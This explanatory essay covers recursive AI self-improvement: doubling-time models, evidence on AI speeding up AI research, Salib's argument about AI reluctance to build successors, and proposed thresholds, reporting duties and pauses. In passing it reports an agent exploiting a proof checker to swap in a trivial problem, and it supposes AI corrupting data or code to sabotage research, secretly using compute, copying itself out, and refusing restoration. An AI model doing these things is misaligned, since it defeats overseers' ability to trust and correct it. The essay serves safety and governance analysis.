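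A limit that regulators set when a system is released can become outdated if the system later improves. Suppose the law limits how much computing power a company may use for training, and a company uses a tenth of the limit. If it then finds an improvement equivalent to training with 20 times more computing power, its model could do better on the tasks the improvement helps with than a model trained at the limit. Someone would have to retest the system whenever it got new tools or a larger memory.

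AI can also speed up a laboratory's research while people still choose the projects and approve the results. Released systems stay the same, but their successors come sooner, so a laboratory might still be using an overseer that it trained and tested on last month's model. The debate experiments suggest that an overseer that works well with one model may not help with the next.

If research runs without people, AI systems choose the experiments, train the next model and decide whether it is good enough. A yearly review could then miss several generations of models. Rules that require human approval would also protect people less, because the approver might no longer understand what they were approving. Systems that needed supervision might even build the overseer for the next model.

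### A model of the doublings

Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 4 months, and each later doubling takes *f* times as long as the one before. If *f* is 1, *n* doublings take 4*n* months. For any other value:

$$\text{months for } n \text{ doublings} = 4 \times \frac{1 - f^n}{1 - f}$$

| *f* | Time for five doublings | Growth in ability in year 1 | Growth in ability in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
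| 1.2 | 30 months | 6 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 20 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 16 months | 10 times | 40 times |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 17 times | no limit |

With *f* at 0.8, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 20 months. No real system can improve without limit, so *f* would have to rise eventually. But a safeguard could fail long before that. A yearly review that allowed for eightfold growth would be slightly too lax in the first year at *f* = 0.9, and much too lax in the second.

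Suppose a laboratory needs two months to train and test a new overseer, and each overseer can cope with one doubling. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last (*f* = 0.8), the first four take 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2 months, and the laboratory just keeps up. The fifth takes only 1.6 months, so from then on, about a year after the start, each new overseer is out of date before it is ready.

A developer would find it hard to tell early on which row of the table applied. Two doublings take 7.2 months with *f* at 0.8 and 8.8 months with *f* at 1.2, a difference of 1.6 months. METR's time horizons are usually uncertain by about one doubling in each direction. With measurements that noisy, the developer might need several more doublings to find out whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

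The value of *f* can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Suppose *f* is 0.8 for the second and third doublings and 1.5 for the next two. The five doublings then take about 19 months, almost the same as at a steady pace. But the third takes only 2.6 months, so a laboratory that needs three months to update its safeguards would fall behind during that doubling.

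### Do returns to AI research grow or shrink?

Davidson uses a simple example to show how progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and three papers contain enough ideas to run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The first doubling therefore takes three months. If the second doubling needs four papers, two AI researchers can write them in two months. If it needs eight papers, they take four months and progress slows down. The value of *f* is two thirds in the first case and four thirds in the second. More generally:

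$$f = \frac{\text{growth in the effort that each doubling needs}}{\text{growth in research capacity from each doubling}}$$

In Davidson's example the bottom number is 2, because AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers doubles. Progress then speeds up if the top number is below 2, meaning that each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the one before. Davidson cited work by the research group Epoch that put the top number slightly below 2 for image-recognition programs, but he warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply to other kinds of AI. Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures in which research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple each year, which makes the top number 2.

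Because the top number is so close to 2, much depends on how far AI raises a laboratory's research capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, which estimate that algorithmic progress would not keep itself accelerating without additional feedback. AI systems doing research could supply that feedback, and might more than double research capacity if each new generation was both better and more numerous. They would add less if people still had to do part of the work.

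Genewein and colleagues list several frictions that could raise *f*. Developers may run short of good training data, money, energy or chips. The current way of building neural networks may not be good enough, and governments may deliberately slow progress. Research may also get harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They doubt that this would hold back AI research for long if AI could do the research itself. A company could probably run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, whereas human researchers take years to train.

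AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out, which could keep a single system close to human level. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity. If this barrier is real, self-improvement might stall at systems only slightly better than the best people, though large groups of such systems could still do far more than any one of them.

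Self-improvement depends on reliable scores, and people find it hard to score work that is better than their own. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a fault in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A system that improved itself using such a checker could get better at fooling the checker without getting better at mathematics.

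Davidson thought the strongest objection to very fast progress was the need to run experiments, because more thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that takes weeks. He considered the months it takes to train a new model a weaker objection. If AI researchers made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still have a 3,333-fold gain. It could also focus on improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better tools.

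### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet contribute enough to AI research for progress to keep speeding up by itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For that to happen, they calculate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use, and say it has been rising.

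Their estimates also fit the doubling model if "ability" means the efficiency of AI algorithms. Their figures imply that doubling this efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a doubling makes research about 1.5 times as productive. If each doubling also needs twice the effort of the last, and doubling the effort doubles the speed, *f* is 2/1.5, or about 1.3. At 15% a point, *f* falls to about 1. These values assume that a company's staff and computing power stay the same. AI companies have been adding both, so their progress can stay fast even if *f* would otherwise be above 1.

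The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, each point would need to raise productivity by only about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for progress to keep speeding up. They call their calculation very rough, so it is weak evidence that the threshold is still some way off.

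The 9% figure also rests on self-reported productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear but the numbers hard to interpret. They also cite Favaro and Clark's report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally better models.

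OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This is strong evidence that its staff use AI much more, but it doesn't show how much their research has sped up. Anthropic's own measurement that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development by August 2026 doesn't show this either, because the share would be just as high if Claude did the work at the same pace as people would have.

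Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. It gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored near the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful preparation for original research, but it doesn't require choosing a good question.

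The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the main constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. If review took a fifth of the time a project used to need, the project could go at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. A laboratory could get past this limit by letting AI do the reviewing, but it would then lose human review as a safeguard.

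The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely. Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep control of research direction and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The company treats full recursive self-improvement as a separate possibility.

Fast progress alone does not show that AI is accelerating its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, improvements build on each other from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast while the number stays below 1. A laboratory that tracks only the pace of progress could therefore be late to notice that the number has passed 1. It would also need to measure how much each model helps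 to build the next one.

### Would an AI system choose to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that a more capable successor could threaten the AI system that built it, for the same reasons that people worry about AI more capable than themselves. He says that words such as "want" can be read as shorthand for how an AI system would act. His argument concerns systems that can decide whether to build a successor.

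Such a system would have no guarantee that its successor would share its goals, because training can produce goals that nobody intended. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key earned it more reward. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

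Suppose a system trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. Its successor might learn that casting clips is more efficient and use all the metal for that. The first system would then get less of what it values, even though the successor made more clips. To prevent this, the first system would have to find its own goals inside its neural network and copy them accurately, which is one of the main unsolved problems in alignment.

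Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which a system becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger of doing so, and align a successor. He expects recognising the danger to come first, since most people can understand the argument but very few can advance AI research. He expects alignment to come last. If so, a system able to improve itself would already see the danger, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the AI systems had some influence over it, but he concedes that people could push it further themselves.

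Commenters on a shorter version of Salib's argument replied that many improvements carry little risk. Wei Dai suggested that a system could start with faster chips or an attached calculator, then use what it learned to check larger changes. Others proposed that the system could make copies of itself and delete them after each task, use narrow AI helpers, or make small changes and keep backups. Salib agreed that some upgrades are safer but expected them to bring smaller gains. He also doubted that backups would help, because a system whose goals had changed might refuse to restore the old version.

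People currently make most of these decisions, and models work on more capable models when told to, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with an early version of Opus 4.8. This shows that AI can speed up AI research whether or not it would choose to, but it doesn't refute Salib, since Sonnet 5 was following instructions.

Even if Salib is right, his conclusion is less comforting than it sounds. He suggests that AI systems might stop people from building better AI by corrupting data, adding faults to code or producing misleading results. If a laboratory's AI systems did this, the laboratory could no longer trust its safety research either.

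### Thresholds for AI research ability

Developers can decide in advance which safeguards they need before AI reaches a certain level of research ability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such thresholds, based on a workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

Clymer and colleagues set their first threshold at the point where a laboratory's productivity in software research would fall more if it lost its AI agents than if it laid off half its researchers and software engineers. By then, they say, staff should thoroughly understand how the laboratory trains and tests its models, even if agents do much of that work. The laboratory should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing without permission, for example to train a model secretly. These safeguards should work even against agents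 that try to get around them.

The second threshold is the point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The definition also requires "little compute", but allows up to 100 times as much as leading developers use for training. By this point, a laboratory should quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risks its research creates. Its security should be able to stop well-funded attackers from stealing its models and the models from copying themselves elsewhere.

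The first threshold is hard to test, because a laboratory would have to take away its agents, or half its staff, to know for certain whether it had crossed the threshold. Managers could estimate the answer, but their estimates would have the same weakness as other self-reported gains. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one would have no automatic consequence. They also write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If ability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years.

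Davidson proposed that laboratories pause if either of two warning signs appeared before their safeguards were ready. The first was software progress in less than 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020–2023 pace. The second was AI that could do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks without help.

The doubling model shows why he needed both. Suppose the normal pace is one doubling every four months, so three years of progress means nine doublings. With *f* at 0.8, nine doublings take just over 17 months. The first sign would appear only after ability had grown 512-fold. A laboratory could react sooner by timing each doubling separately, since the fifth takes less than half as long as the first. But these shorter measurements would be noisier and cause more false alarms.

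A threshold in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar delay. AI could reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Three months at five times the normal speed equals 15 months of ordinary progress. The framework also had an earlier test, whether a model worked as a superhuman research scientist, but testers would have to measure a lead over humans that may at first be very small.

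### Reporting duties and agreed pauses

Governments can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes tested models before public release but had no way to track the models that laboratories used internally. If AI speeds up research, the most capable models may stay inside the laboratory for an important period. Clymer and colleagues suggest continuous testing of internal models and interviews with technical staff, and add that governments might need new powers to act quickly on the findings.

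California's SB 53 covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. With *f* at 0.8, ability would grow by about two thirds in the first three months and more than fourfold in the three months after the first year. Requiring a report each time ability doubled would keep up with this growth better than a fixed schedule, as long as the developer measured ability honestly.

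Reports may not help much if no laboratory is willing to stop. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would only change who is in the lead. Anthropic has called for a system that would let leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and check that the others had done so.

It would be difficult to check whether laboratories were complying with an agreement. Davidson pointed out that laboratories can roughly estimate how many chips their rivals have but can't easily see improvements in their rivals' software, so each might suspect the others of secretly moving ahead. A ban on large training runs would miss many improvements, because fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, and new tools may need no training at all. An agreement might therefore also have to limit how much computing laboratories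 give to AI researchers, which inspectors could measure more easily than the quality of the researchers' ideas.

Davidson proposed that a trusted outside body, such as a government agency, should approve the riskiest decisions at every leading laboratory. A cautious company would then have less reason to fear that a careless rival would overtake it. He also wanted each laboratory to publish a speed limit, meaning the fastest progress it could handle safely, and to raise the limit as its safeguards improved. For example, the laboratory that needs two months to prepare each overseer would slow its research if a doubling was likely to take less time than that. In 2023 Davidson thought no laboratory was ready for progress at ten times the pace of that time.
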